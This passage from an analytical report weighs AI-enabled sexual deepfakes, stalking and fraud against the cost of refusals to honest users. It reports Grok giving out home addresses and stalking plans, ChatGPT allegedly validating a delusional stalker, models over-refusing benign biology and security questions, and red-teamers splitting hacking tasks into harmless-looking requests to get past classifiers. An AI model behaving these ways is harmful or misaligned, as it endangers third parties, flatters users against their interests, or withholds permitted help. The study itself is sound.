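The sites usually offer a few free images, then charge 10 to 50 cents per image. An automated scan found the names of ordinary payment companies on many of them, including Square on 39 and Stripe on 25, but the institute did not check whether those companies processed the payments. When its researchers followed the payment process on 28 sites, they found card payments that passed through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for banks and card companies to see what the customer is buying. At least four of the 28 accepted Telegram Stars, an in-app currency that people can buy through Apple's or Google's app store.

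Many sites also pay people to bring in customers. One claims to have paid $2.6 million in commissions, at up to 40% of what those customers spent. If that is true, the customers spent at least $6.5 million on that site, although a site recruiting promoters has a reason to exaggerate.

Estimates of the nudify industry's total revenue differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, puts it at up to $36 million a year. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reports $3.9 billion for 135 phone apps, with 5.5 billion downloads. That is two downloads for every three people on Earth, so most must be of apps that people install for other purposes. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, names Grok as one of the apps. The $3.9 billion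 is therefore the revenue of apps that can nudify, whatever people use them for, so the $36 million is a better guide to what people pay for nudification.

### Which tools do the most harm

No study has measured what share of user-directed harm comes from tools without safeguards. For sexual images, the best evidence comes from one board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where users post a photo of someone and ask others to make a fake nude or sexual video. Cui and colleagues collected the board's threads for 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 of these fakes. They used commercial detection software to guess which model made each one.

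The software attributed 58% of the traceable images to two families of open-weight models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and 74% of the videos to the open-weight models Wan and Hunyuan. These attributions are guesses and exclude the 2,363 images in which someone had altered only the clothing in a real photo. The board also attracts hobbyists who run their own models, so the shares may differ among schoolchildren using a phone app.

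Open-weight models seem to play an even larger part in the making of child abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls such models the "tool of choice" for offenders. The foundation, a British charity that finds these images and works to remove them, assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. That rise partly depends on where its analysts looked and what the public reported, according to the foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Some offenders' forums ban members who use cloud services to make the images, because they fear that the company could identify them. Monitoring evidently deters these people from using cloud services but not from making the images.

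Other evidence points to mainstream products. Grok made an estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day, while the 4chan board averaged fewer than 600 items a day. The 4chan items were far more explicit, and the board is only one of many sources. If one in ten of the 40 million monthly visitors to nudification sites made a single image, those sites would produce 4 million a month. But nobody has published how many they actually produce, so it isn't clear whether Grok's output at its worst was unusually high or just more visible.

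The limited evidence on fraud suggests that scammers mainly use mainstream assistants. OpenAI was still finding organised scam groups among its users in February 2026. They mostly wanted translation and office work, so they had little reason to set up a model of their own. Surveillance agencies have used both mainstream assistants and models they run themselves. The share of harm involving each kind of tool probably varies a great deal by type of harm, and a single overall figure would mean little even if somebody could calculate it.

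### When the user goes elsewhere

According to the displacement argument, a refusal protects nobody if a scammer can get the same help from another tool, and it may inconvenience honest users who ask for similar things. OpenAI has published a case that seems to support this argument.

In October 2025 a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The plan included posting hostile comments about her and sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

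OpenAI's investigators found posts online that matched the report, and the posts did not seem to come from OpenAI's models. The user's other reports mentioned the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen, which the operators ran on their own computers. OpenAI doesn't show that either model planned this campaign. The operators may not have needed a model to plan it, since the user brought a six-part draft to ChatGPT and the wider effort employed at least hundreds of people.

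The campaign reached almost nobody. Its YouTube videos had at most four views, and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The refusal didn't stop the campaign, and there is no way to tell whether the refusal weakened it. Social media companies also removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, by the user's own count, and OpenAI concluded from its cases that the popularity of the accounts posting the material mattered more than the use of AI.

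### What it costs to switch

State agencies with large staffs are the users most able to find a substitute when an assistant refuses. Refusing other users can still prevent harm if the alternative takes more effort, costs more, works less well or reaches fewer people.

Running an open-weight model takes some skill. According to Cui and colleagues, most people who ask for images on the 4chan board can't make them, so they depend on a small group of active producers, one of whom made 780 items. Others hire freelancers. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identifies 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on the freelancing website Fiverr. About 83% of them included features that could produce deepfakes, and some sellers would train a custom model. For still images, skill is now barely a barrier, because nudification websites require none and charge well under a dollar an image. Video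 is still harder to make at home because many people can't afford the hardware.

Open-weight models also lag behind the best commercial ones, but the Internet Watch Foundation puts the gap at only several months and says experts expect it to narrow. An abuser who is satisfied with the quality of last year's commercial models loses nothing by switching to an open-weight one.

The difference in reach may matter more. Grok's pictures appeared in front of the woman's own followers, whereas on 4chan, fake nudes of people who aren't famous rarely leave the thread in which they first appear. They can still do harm if an abuser sends one to the woman's employer or friends. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue quotes a 4chan user who wanted a fake nude of a woman to leak into her group chat. But for someone who wants to humiliate a person in public, a tool that makes and publishes the picture in one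 step is more useful than one that only makes it.

The limits on Grok offer a chance to measure how many users move to other tools when one is restricted. The institute found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most were posted between late December and 11 January, just before xAI tightened its safeguards. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. If most of the people who stopped asking had moved to nudification websites, visits to those sites should have jumped in mid-January. The institute published only an average for December to March, which would hide such a jump, but the monthly figures behind it could show whether one occurred. People who had only joined a craze on X were probably the least likely to look for a substitute.

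### Who can still intervene

Better training of ChatGPT or Claude does not protect a woman whose photo someone uploads to a nudification site. The harm is hard to prevent, consistent with the difficulty claim, but changing the model's behaviour is no longer a way to prevent it. Prevention is left to the companies the sites depend on and to the police.

The nudification sites share a few suppliers. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attack, serves 104 of the 181 in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit. An earlier audit, cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), found that 53 of 85 sites let users log in with a Google account. The institute says suppliers may not know what these customers do. A site may close when a supplier drops it. MrDeepFakes, a deepfake pornography site with more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a service provider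 cut it off and it lost its data. Nudification sites may be harder to close for long, because many operators run several at once and can move quickly to another supplier.

Social media companies could remove advertising for "nudify" tools. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes accounts on X with names like "Nudify" that promote the tools. His organisation, the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, reported a post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes, and X replied that it broke no rules. X also refused the group's request for data to study the problem. Facebook and Instagram block searches for "nudify", but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found over 600 identical advertisements for such tools there in 2025. Removing the advertising might not reduce traffic much. Only 3.6% of visits to the ten busiest sites came directly from social media, compared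 with 25% from search engines and more than half from people who went straight to the site. Some of those people presumably first heard of the site on social media, so the true effect would be larger than 3.6% by an unknown amount.

App stores have the most direct control, since Apple and Google approve every app they list and both prohibit nudification. The institute easily found nudify apps in both stores in March 2026, and by June the same searches no longer showed them. Yet in October the Tech Transparency Project, using test accounts for a 13-year-old boy, found 135 apps capable of nudification. The companies may have removed the apps that advertised nudification and missed those that described it differently. Sherman, who campaigns against these apps, cites a WIRED investigation that found a network of over 400 apps for making deepfakes. Apps that Apple and Google had removed from their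 stores also kept working on the test phones, so removal did not protect victims from people who had already installed them.

Payment companies can cut off a site's income, but the site can still take cryptocurrency. Police have to find the operator before they can act. The institute could identify only 14 companies behind the 181 sites, and none was registered in a single country with transparent ownership. One of the busiest sites has company registrations in Belize and in England, including one at a residential address in Norwich, and its terms of service specify Estonian law.

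## Court cases and tests on stalking, doxxing and locating people from photos

A stalker is usually easier to identify than the owner of a nudification site, because the victim often knows him. When prosecutors charge him, court records can show what he did before he had an AI assistant and what he did with one.

### Harmless facts that add up

Doxxing means publishing private details about someone, such as a home address or phone number, to expose them to harassment. Photo geolocation means working out where someone took a picture.

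A stalker who knows where a woman lives, when she leaves work and which gym she likes knows where and when to wait for her. Her neighbours, colleagues and followers each know one of these facts, but can't do much harm with it alone. State surveillance systems, such as the one a consultant designed with Claude in Mali, combine facts about millions of people in the same way.

An assistant may not notice the harm, because each fact can already be public and a request for any one of them looks ordinary. (For a woman who has moved to escape someone, though, the address alone is dangerous.)

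Photos also reveal more when combined with other information. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) tested models on Korean street views, sometimes adding captions that imitated what people reveal online. The most revealing captions raised accuracy substantially, and the type of input mattered more than the model's size or design.

### How closely a model can place a photo

To test how well a model can locate a photo, researchers measure the distance between its guess and the true location, then count the guesses within a chosen limit. *VeilLens* (2026) uses 500 street photos from 18 European cities and sets limits of 0.5 km for a block, 1 km for a street, 5 km for a neighbourhood, 10 km for a city and 100 km for a region. It treats any guess within 10 km as a privacy failure.

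The choice of limit matters because a circle with a radius of 10 km covers about 314 square kilometres, while one with a radius of 0.5 km covers less than one. Even the larger circle tells a violent ex-husband a lot if he has lost track of a woman, though it adds little for a stalker who already knows which city she lives in.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of photo. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images. The models did poorly on generic street views, but accuracy reached 61% on images resembling social media posts. People tend to photograph distinctive places, which may explain the difference. *Not Where You Think* (2026) excluded famous landmarks and any location data stored in the files, and found that reasoning models, which work through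 a problem step by step before answering, could still infer locations from ordinary pictures.

Some published scores for locating photos are probably too high. *Where or Who?* (2026) audited five standard collections of test photos. In four of them, between 56% and 98% of the pictures came from photographers whose other work was in the data that a system trains on or searches. The system can then score well by recognising the photographer instead of the place. In one example, a system located a photo by matching it to others by the same person, and missed by thousands of kilometres without them. The high scores may still reflect the risk to people who post a lot, because their other pictures are online too.

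Refusal rates are harder to establish. In *GEO-Detective* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o named the right city for about a quarter of the photos and answered "unknown" for about half, so about half of its guesses were right. But "unknown" could mean that the model refused or that it couldn't tell. A notice on the picture prohibiting geolocation raised the share of "unknown" answers from 54% to 74%. When GPT-4o worked in several steps as an agent, the share was only 17% despite the notice, so such notices offer little protection against a system that works this way.

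*GeoRC* (2026) suggests that models may now be nearly as accurate as the best human players of GeoGuessr, an online game about identifying places from street views. It compared the reasoning of several models with that of three champions, including the reigning world champion, Radu Casapu. Even the best model, GPT-4.1, explained its guesses less well than the champions did.

Poor explanations are a bigger problem for honest users than for stalkers. A journalist trying to find where someone filmed an attack, a detective, or a family looking for a missing person needs evidence they can check, while a stalker can go to the place and look. Grainge and colleagues also list disaster response, navigation and geography teaching among the benefits of geolocation, so a provider that blocked it altogether would deprive many people of something useful.

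Few people can work out where a photo was taken as well as a champion GeoGuessr player, and a stalker would once have had to find one willing to help him. Even a moderately accurate AI assistant is therefore a real help to him, especially if he has many photos of the same person.

### Asking Grok where someone lives

Finding an address usually takes less skill. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, list many Americans' home addresses, and a chatbot with web access can search those lists.

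Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* describes a test in which the news site Futurism gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures. Grok immediately supplied ten correct home addresses, seven outdated ones and four correct workplaces. It often added unrequested phone numbers, email addresses and lists of relatives, and it refused outright only once. In a dozen cases it gave details of other people, often with similar names, which could lead a stalker to the wrong person's home.

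ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests, citing privacy. xAI's terms of service prohibit violating a person's privacy. The company did not respond to Futurism's questions. A sample of 33 names is too small to give a reliable rate, but it shows that Grok lacked a safeguard its competitors had.

*Dear Chatbots, Don’t Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*, by the American privacy group EPIC, reports that Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI also refused to give out a home address, at least at first. But the request didn't name anyone, so the chatbots had no address to disclose. Futurism's test is better evidence because it used real names.

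The addresses Grok found were already online, so it mainly saved users effort. Broker sites are cluttered, and Harrison Dupré found Grok remarkably efficient at searching them and comparing the results with social media profiles and workplace websites. Someone who is furious for one evening might have given up without that help, though a man who has stalked someone for years would probably have done the work himself.

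As with the blunt requests for fake nudes, three competitors' refusals suggest that xAI could have prevented most of this. Grok sometimes helped even when the user's aim was clear. Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* that, in a later test, Grok wrote detailed stalking plans and suggested hotels where the user could "surprise" a real celebrity.

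### Sixteen years of stalking, ten months of chatbots

James Florence, an IT worker in Massachusetts, stalked more than a dozen women he knew between 2008 and 2024. He hacked their accounts, impersonated them and posted thousands of fake sexual images of them, often with their names and addresses. A judge sentenced him to nine years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025).

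Between about September 2023 and July 2024, Florence created at least three chatbots that posed as one of his victims. He gave them her personal details, so if a stranger asked where she lived, a chatbot could reply with her real address and "Why don't you come over?"

Florence admitted to this in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which also describes how much he did without a chatbot. By 2011 he was putting victims' faces on other women's naked bodies. He also wrote a sexual profile of one victim that included her home address. The chatbots automated a method he already used, since they could answer strangers at any hour without his help. They may well have brought his victim more unwanted attention, but he had harassed women for 15 years before making them and would probably have continued without them.

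In other cases it is harder to tell how much AI added. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler received a single 15-year prison sentence for crimes that involved both real and AI-generated sexual images, as well as threats of violence.

### When the chatbot takes the user's side

Brett Dadig, a would-be influencer from the Pittsburgh area, pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts of stalking and threats. He had harassed 11 women, some of whom worked at gyms, in several states. He turned up at their homes and workplaces, posted their names and locations online, and talked about breaking their jaws, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker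 sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". According to prosecutors quoted in Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*, he claimed it had told him that his "haters" were sharpening him, that he might meet his future wife at a gym, and that he should keep messaging women.

Some of this would be ordinary advice for a lonely man who wasn't threatening anyone. It would be much worse if Dadig had told ChatGPT that two of the women had protection orders against him, but the published quotations don't show whether he did. They come from Dadig himself, who may have left out any warnings ChatGPT gave. His guilty plea establishes what he did to the women, but it doesn't confirm what ChatGPT told him.

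It is also unclear how much difference the advice made. Court Watch reports that several Pittsburgh gyms banned Dadig for harassing women in the summer of 2024, while the conduct he admitted to began in May 2025. If the earlier date is right, ChatGPT may have encouraged a habit he already had. According to TribLive, his lawyer said that he had bipolar disorder, was severely ill at the time and went into hospital three times in the autumn. If ChatGPT did encourage him, it served him badly too, since he wanted a wife and instead went to prison.

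In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint her law firm filed in April, an anonymous woman alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her. The man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. When Doe urged him to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT scored him "a level 10 in sanity". By his own account, ChatGPT had once disagreed with him about his health but came to agree after thousands of hours of his input.

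Doe says ChatGPT also wrote dozens of reports on her that looked like clinical assessments. One gave the user an integrity score of 96% and Doe 26%. Another referred to a psychological citation style that doesn't exist. He sent these reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. He also left her threatening voicemails, which didn't require AI, but he could hardly have written so many professional-looking documents so quickly without it.

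According to Doe, OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. In August 2025 it closed the man's account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal, then restored the account the next day and apologised. In November she told OpenAI that he was using ChatGPT to stalk her. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she never heard from it again. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included making bomb threats, and a court found him unfit to stand trial.

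These are Doe's allegations, and she doesn't have the man's chat logs. Her lawyers worked from the reports he sent her and emails he copied her on. OpenAI said it had continued to improve ChatGPT's responses in sensitive moments with help from mental health clinicians, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

If Doe's account is accurate, ChatGPT failed both her and the man using it. An assistant that had told him he was ill might have spared her much of the harassment, so progress on the single-principal problem would have helped a third party here. This counts against the claim that serving users perfectly would not reduce such harms. But it depends on what serving him means. He apparently wanted the reports, and an assistant that tried only to do what he wanted at that moment would have written them. Christiano admits that "what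 H wants" is hard to pin down, and that difficulty matters a great deal when H is delusional.

### How anyone found out

In another case, a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI itself reported him to the FBI. In May 2026 federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). Officers visited the woman and learned that he had also been harassing her directly. He pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and two other felonies, and received eight years' probation.

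*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that the man claimed to have bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. The police file contained only his side of the conversation, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT encouraged him or tried to calm him down. Either way, his use of ChatGPT probably made the woman safer, because nobody would have seen the same plans in a private notebook. That protection depended on OpenAI reviewing private conversations, which is a drawback for users who are only venting.

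AI's role in these cases became known because the users revealed it themselves. Dadig talked about ChatGPT on his podcast, Doe's former boyfriend sent her the reports ChatGPT wrote, and Florence let strangers use his chatbots. A stalker who asks a chatbot for an address and drives there leaves his victim no sign that he used AI. Court cases therefore probably overrepresent people who confide in a chatbot or show off what it wrote, and underrepresent those who use it to look things up.

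The cases are much more useful than the FBI's complaint counts for understanding how an assistant can contribute to stalking, but they can't show how common this is. Providers could at least count how often users ask for a private person's address and how often the assistant supplies it.

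## What refusals cost honest users

A man who wants to follow his former girlfriend might ask an assistant how GPS trackers work and where people hide them on a car. She might ask the same thing if he keeps turning up wherever she goes. Refusing both of them may slow him down, but it also makes it harder for her to find the tracker.

Some requests that could help a fraudster come from honest users. People with motor neurone disease often lose the ability to speak, and some clone their voices while they still can. A bank that trains its staff to spot fraud needs convincing scam messages to show them. A swindler who phones grandparents wants both a cloned voice and a convincing message. When an assistant can't tell these people apart, it has to treat them alike, so any restriction that protects the swindler's victims also makes the assistant less useful to the honest users.

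### When a refusal is worth its cost

Suppose a provider receives the same dual-use request from many people and must either help all of them or refuse all of them. Let q be the share who are malicious, B the average benefit to an honest user, H the average harm from one misuse, and s the fraction of that harm that a refusal really prevents. Per request, refusing everyone prevents qsH of harm on average and costs honest users (1 − q)B. Refusing is better when

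qsH > (1 − q)B

which rearranges to

q > B / (B + sH)

If B is $5 and H is $10,000 (both invented figures), and refusals prevent all the harm (s = 1), the threshold is 5/10,005, or about 1 in 2,000. The provider should then refuse even if 1,990 of every 2,000 people asking are honest. If refusals prevent only a tenth of the harm (s = 0.1), the threshold rises to 5/1,005, or about 1 in 200.

All four quantities are hard to measure. Providers can estimate q from the misuse they catch, but they miss an unknown amount. The value of q also varies with the setting, since a hospital's voice-preservation service presumably attracts fewer swindlers than an anonymous app. Sometimes a provider can judge q from the kind of request. In July 2026 Anthropic allowed its Claude Opus 5 model to look for security flaws in source code, the text programmers write, but continued to block the same search in compiled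 programs because it considers that search more often a step toward an attack.

The average harm H depends heavily on rare disasters. If one misuse in biology could do a billion dollars of harm, the threshold for refusing falls to about 1 malicious user in 200 million, and a provider would refuse almost every biologist who asked a related question. The benefit B can also be large. If a cloned voice is worth $5,000 to a typical honest customer, because many of them are losing their own voices, a provider should refuse only when more than a third of the people asking are malicious.

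The value of s depends on whether the malicious user can get the same help elsewhere, for example from a model without safety training, as Riedl and Desai note in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025). But honest users can also go elsewhere, so a refusal harms them less. If other tools cut B and s by the same proportion, the threshold stays the same. The availability of other tools is a reason to refuse less often only if malicious users are more willing or able to switch than honest ones. That is plausible for a professional scam group, but less so for someone who is angry for one evening.

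The formula also counts a dollar lost by a grandmother the same as a dollar's worth of help denied to a patient. Anyone who thinks it worse to help cause a loss than to withhold a benefit should use a larger H. (The provider itself usually bears little of either.)

### How often assistants refuse honest requests

Early tests of over-refusal checked whether assistants refused safe prompts because they contained alarming words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. XSTest (2023) has 250 safe prompts of this general kind and 200 harmful ones for comparison. OR-Bench (2024) is much larger.

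Scores that combine needless refusals and harmful answers can mislead. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) weights XSTest's safe prompts by 250/450 and its harmful ones by 200/450. A model that scores well on this measure would suit a world in which 44% of users are malicious and a needless refusal is as bad as a harmful answer, but neither is likely to be true in real use.

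Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models on prompts from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated, which makes them too easy to tell the best models apart.

Anthropic also found very few needless refusals in its own tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. It compares each model with and without the standing instructions it receives on Anthropic's website, claude.ai.

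| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, model alone | Same, on claude.ai | Honest requests refused, model alone | Same, on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The instructions cut Fable 5.1's rate of harmful answers to malicious requests by almost five percentage points and made it refuse about one more honest request in 300. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on q, the share of sensitive requests that are malicious. If q were one in 1,000, then over a million sensitive requests the instructions would stop about 49 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 needless refusals, or 70 for each harmful answer stopped. If B is $5 and H is $10,000, the instructions are easily worth using.

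These results only partly support the idea that assistants that understand their users better will also protect outsiders better. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time and refused the fewest honest requests, but it was also the least safe of the four without the website's instructions. Most of its safety gap with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where the person at risk is usually the user. But in longer conversations without those instructions, it also did worse than its predecessor on tracking and surveillance, which concerns third parties.

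### Who gets refused most

Anthropic ran those tests without the classifiers that screen conversations in the real product, and the classifiers cause many of the refusals. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic warned that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and when they did, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead.

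Refusals can average under 5% overall and still be very common for a few professions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report on outside tests of Fable 5, the model refused nearly all of the biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing company Vals AI. On another test, it refused about 35% of the long practical tasks, and its safeguards had flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

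*RefusalBench* (2026) found the same pattern in older models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at benign biology prompts, and Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. The exact rates mean little because there were only 12 benign prompts, each tried five times. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused less than 1% of the full set in its original wording, which included prompts that weren't benign. Both a biologist and someone with worse intentions could avoid nearly all the refusals by switching to one of those two models.

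The classifiers on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 block less defensive security work than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking. The safeguards also affect people whose work has nothing to do with security. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post about Anthropic's published scores, paddo (2026) notes that on a programming test that didn't involve security, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards.

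These tests sort refusals by subject, so they can't show how often an assistant turns away an abuse survivor or a patient. The high refusal rates in biology and hacking also reflect fears of mass harm more than of fraud or stalking. For requests that could hurt one person at a time, the harm from helping and the harm from refusing are usually closer in size, so providers have more reason to look for a response between full help and refusal.

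### Partial help

OpenAI's main alternative to refusal is to leave out only the dangerous part of an answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to do this. During training, a scoring system rated each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplied the two ratings. A dangerous answer therefore scored zero however useful it was, and a safe but useless one scored little. An answer could count as helpful if it offered a safer alternative to what the user had asked for. If a user stated an intention to hurt someone, the model was to refuse even general information it would normally give.

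Yuan and colleagues illustrate the change with a question about the electrical circuit for setting off fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model, o3, gave full specifications when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". GPT-5 withheld the figures even for the first version, but it named the relevant safety standards, suggested asking the manufacturer for data and offered to draft a checklist. A professional can get the figures that way, but it takes longer.

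On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. People who compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's as safe. They found GPT-5's answer more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32%. GPT-5 is better than o3 in other ways, so OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained to give partial help was about as safe as the other (90% compared with 87%), and raters found its answers more helpful 53% of the time and the other's 30%.

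That is good evidence that all-or-nothing refusal was wasteful, but weaker evidence that honest users got what they needed, because the reviewers hadn't asked the questions themselves. A reviewer may accept a checklist that would not satisfy a technician with a show that evening. OpenAI has kept the approach, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of safe completions for agents and for users under 18 as well.

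Partial help can also give away too much. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, and tested 20 models on them. On the dual-use versions, answers that stayed on the risky topic but kept to generalities were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task were unsafe only 19% of the time. An AI model graded the answers, and its harm ratings for dual-use answers were noticeably further from the human average than a typical person's were, so the exact rates are doubtful. But the gap between 58% and 19% is probably too wide for grading errors to explain.

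In the tracker question, a general account of where people hide trackers still helps the man who wants to hide one. Instructions for searching a car and reporting what she finds help the woman more, though they also hint at which places he should avoid.

The models also reacted to trivial changes in wording. Uppaal and colleagues worded each dual-use request five ways, and in a quarter of these sets of five, a model answered some versions safely and others unsafely. A malicious user can keep rewording a request until one version works, while an honest user may give up after a refusal. Models' answers to dual-use requests about privacy were often unsafe and seldom useful, among the worst of any subject on both measures.

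The threshold formula also applies to partial help. Suppose a partial answer gives honest users 80% of the benefit and malicious users only 10% of the means to do harm. With the same $5 benefit, $10,000 harm and s = 1 as before, a full answer is best if fewer than about 1 in 9,000 people asking are malicious, a refusal is best if more than about 1 in 250 are, and a partial answer is best in between. Because that range is wide, a provider with only a rough idea of q could still be fairly confident of choosing correctly.

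But for some tasks, an assistant can't help with only a safe part. The bank needs a scam message that would fool its staff, and the same message would also fool a customer. A patient needs a voice clone that sounds very much like him.

### Checks and monitoring

A provider can also try to find out who is asking. Some voice-cloning companies require the voice's owner to record a spoken consent sentence. A patient can do this before his voice fails, but a daughter who wants to clone her late father's voice from old recordings can't meet the requirement.

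Anthropic does something similar for organisations, offering Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. Those who pass its life sciences programme get looser safeguards in biology, and it plans a comparable programme for cybersecurity. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept this arrangement for its newest model. Vetting suits a laboratory or a bank, which can document what it does, but it would be a poor way to help a woman who has just left a violent partner and may have no document that proves it. Verifying users' identities also doesn't reveal their intentions, since most of the stalkers in court records could have passed an identity check.

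A provider could also let the assistant help first and then monitor for misuse. This spares honest users most refusals, and it can catch a scam group whose purpose becomes clear only over many requests. It does little against a single misuse that is over in minutes, like the call to the grandmother. It also requires the provider to keep and examine conversations, which someone asking about an abusive husband may mind more than a refusal.

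### Is the conflict only missing information?

The patient doesn't want the grandmother's money, and she would be glad for him to keep his voice. Their interests conflict only because the provider can't tell him from the swindler. Refusals therefore seem to set honest users against possible victims, since each safeguard for one group makes things worse for the other.

This reply is correct under the formula. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious and the other figures stay the same. Helping everyone causes $10 of harm per request, and refusing everyone costs honest users about $5. A provider that knew each person's intentions would avoid both losses by helping honest users and refusing malicious ones. The only remaining conflict would be between the swindler and the grandmother.

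Assistants become more useful when users explain why they are asking. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, took 398 requests that sounded harmful, gave each an innocent purpose and listed the information a user with that purpose would need. The 14 models they tested supplied 10.5% to 37.6% of that information when the request left out the purpose, and 25.1% to 72.1% when it was included. In longer conversations, giving a reason helped a good deal, while complaining about a refusal made the next answer less useful than average.

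Users' explanations also made the models less safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer in 12.2% of the conversations in which users clarified their purpose, compared with 7.9% of first replies. For the open-weight model Qwen3-Next-80B, the rate rose from 9.4% to 65.0%. Part of this increase arises only because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to produce a harmful answer, but harm scores rose less in conversations without an explanation.

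Every user in this experiment was honest by design, but a real swindler can also claim to work in a bank's training department. If an assistant believes everyone who gives a good reason, the reason soon stops helping it tell honest users from dishonest ones. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

Malicious users can also hide their purpose by dividing up the work. Testers from Trajectory Labs, whom Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, broke hacking tasks into requests that each looked defensive or educational. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal, but in four sessions the testers assembled a working attack with the help of a weaker model. Better information would therefore remove the conflict between the patient and the grandmother, but the swindler has every reason to hide it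 from the provider.

A provider can learn more about its users by checking their identities and storing their conversations. This protects possible victims but reduces honest users' privacy, and people can reasonably disagree about how much privacy to give up. Collecting more information can't resolve that disagreement, because the collection is what users object to.

In other cases the provider knows exactly what the user wants, and the user's interests still clash with a third party's. Suppose a reporter has hospital records showing that a surgeon concealed a series of botched operations. She hides nothing about her purpose when she asks an assistant to organise the evidence and write the article as forcefully as the facts allow. The article is accurate and lawful, and it will probably end the surgeon's career. The surgeon would object just as much if he knew her purpose.

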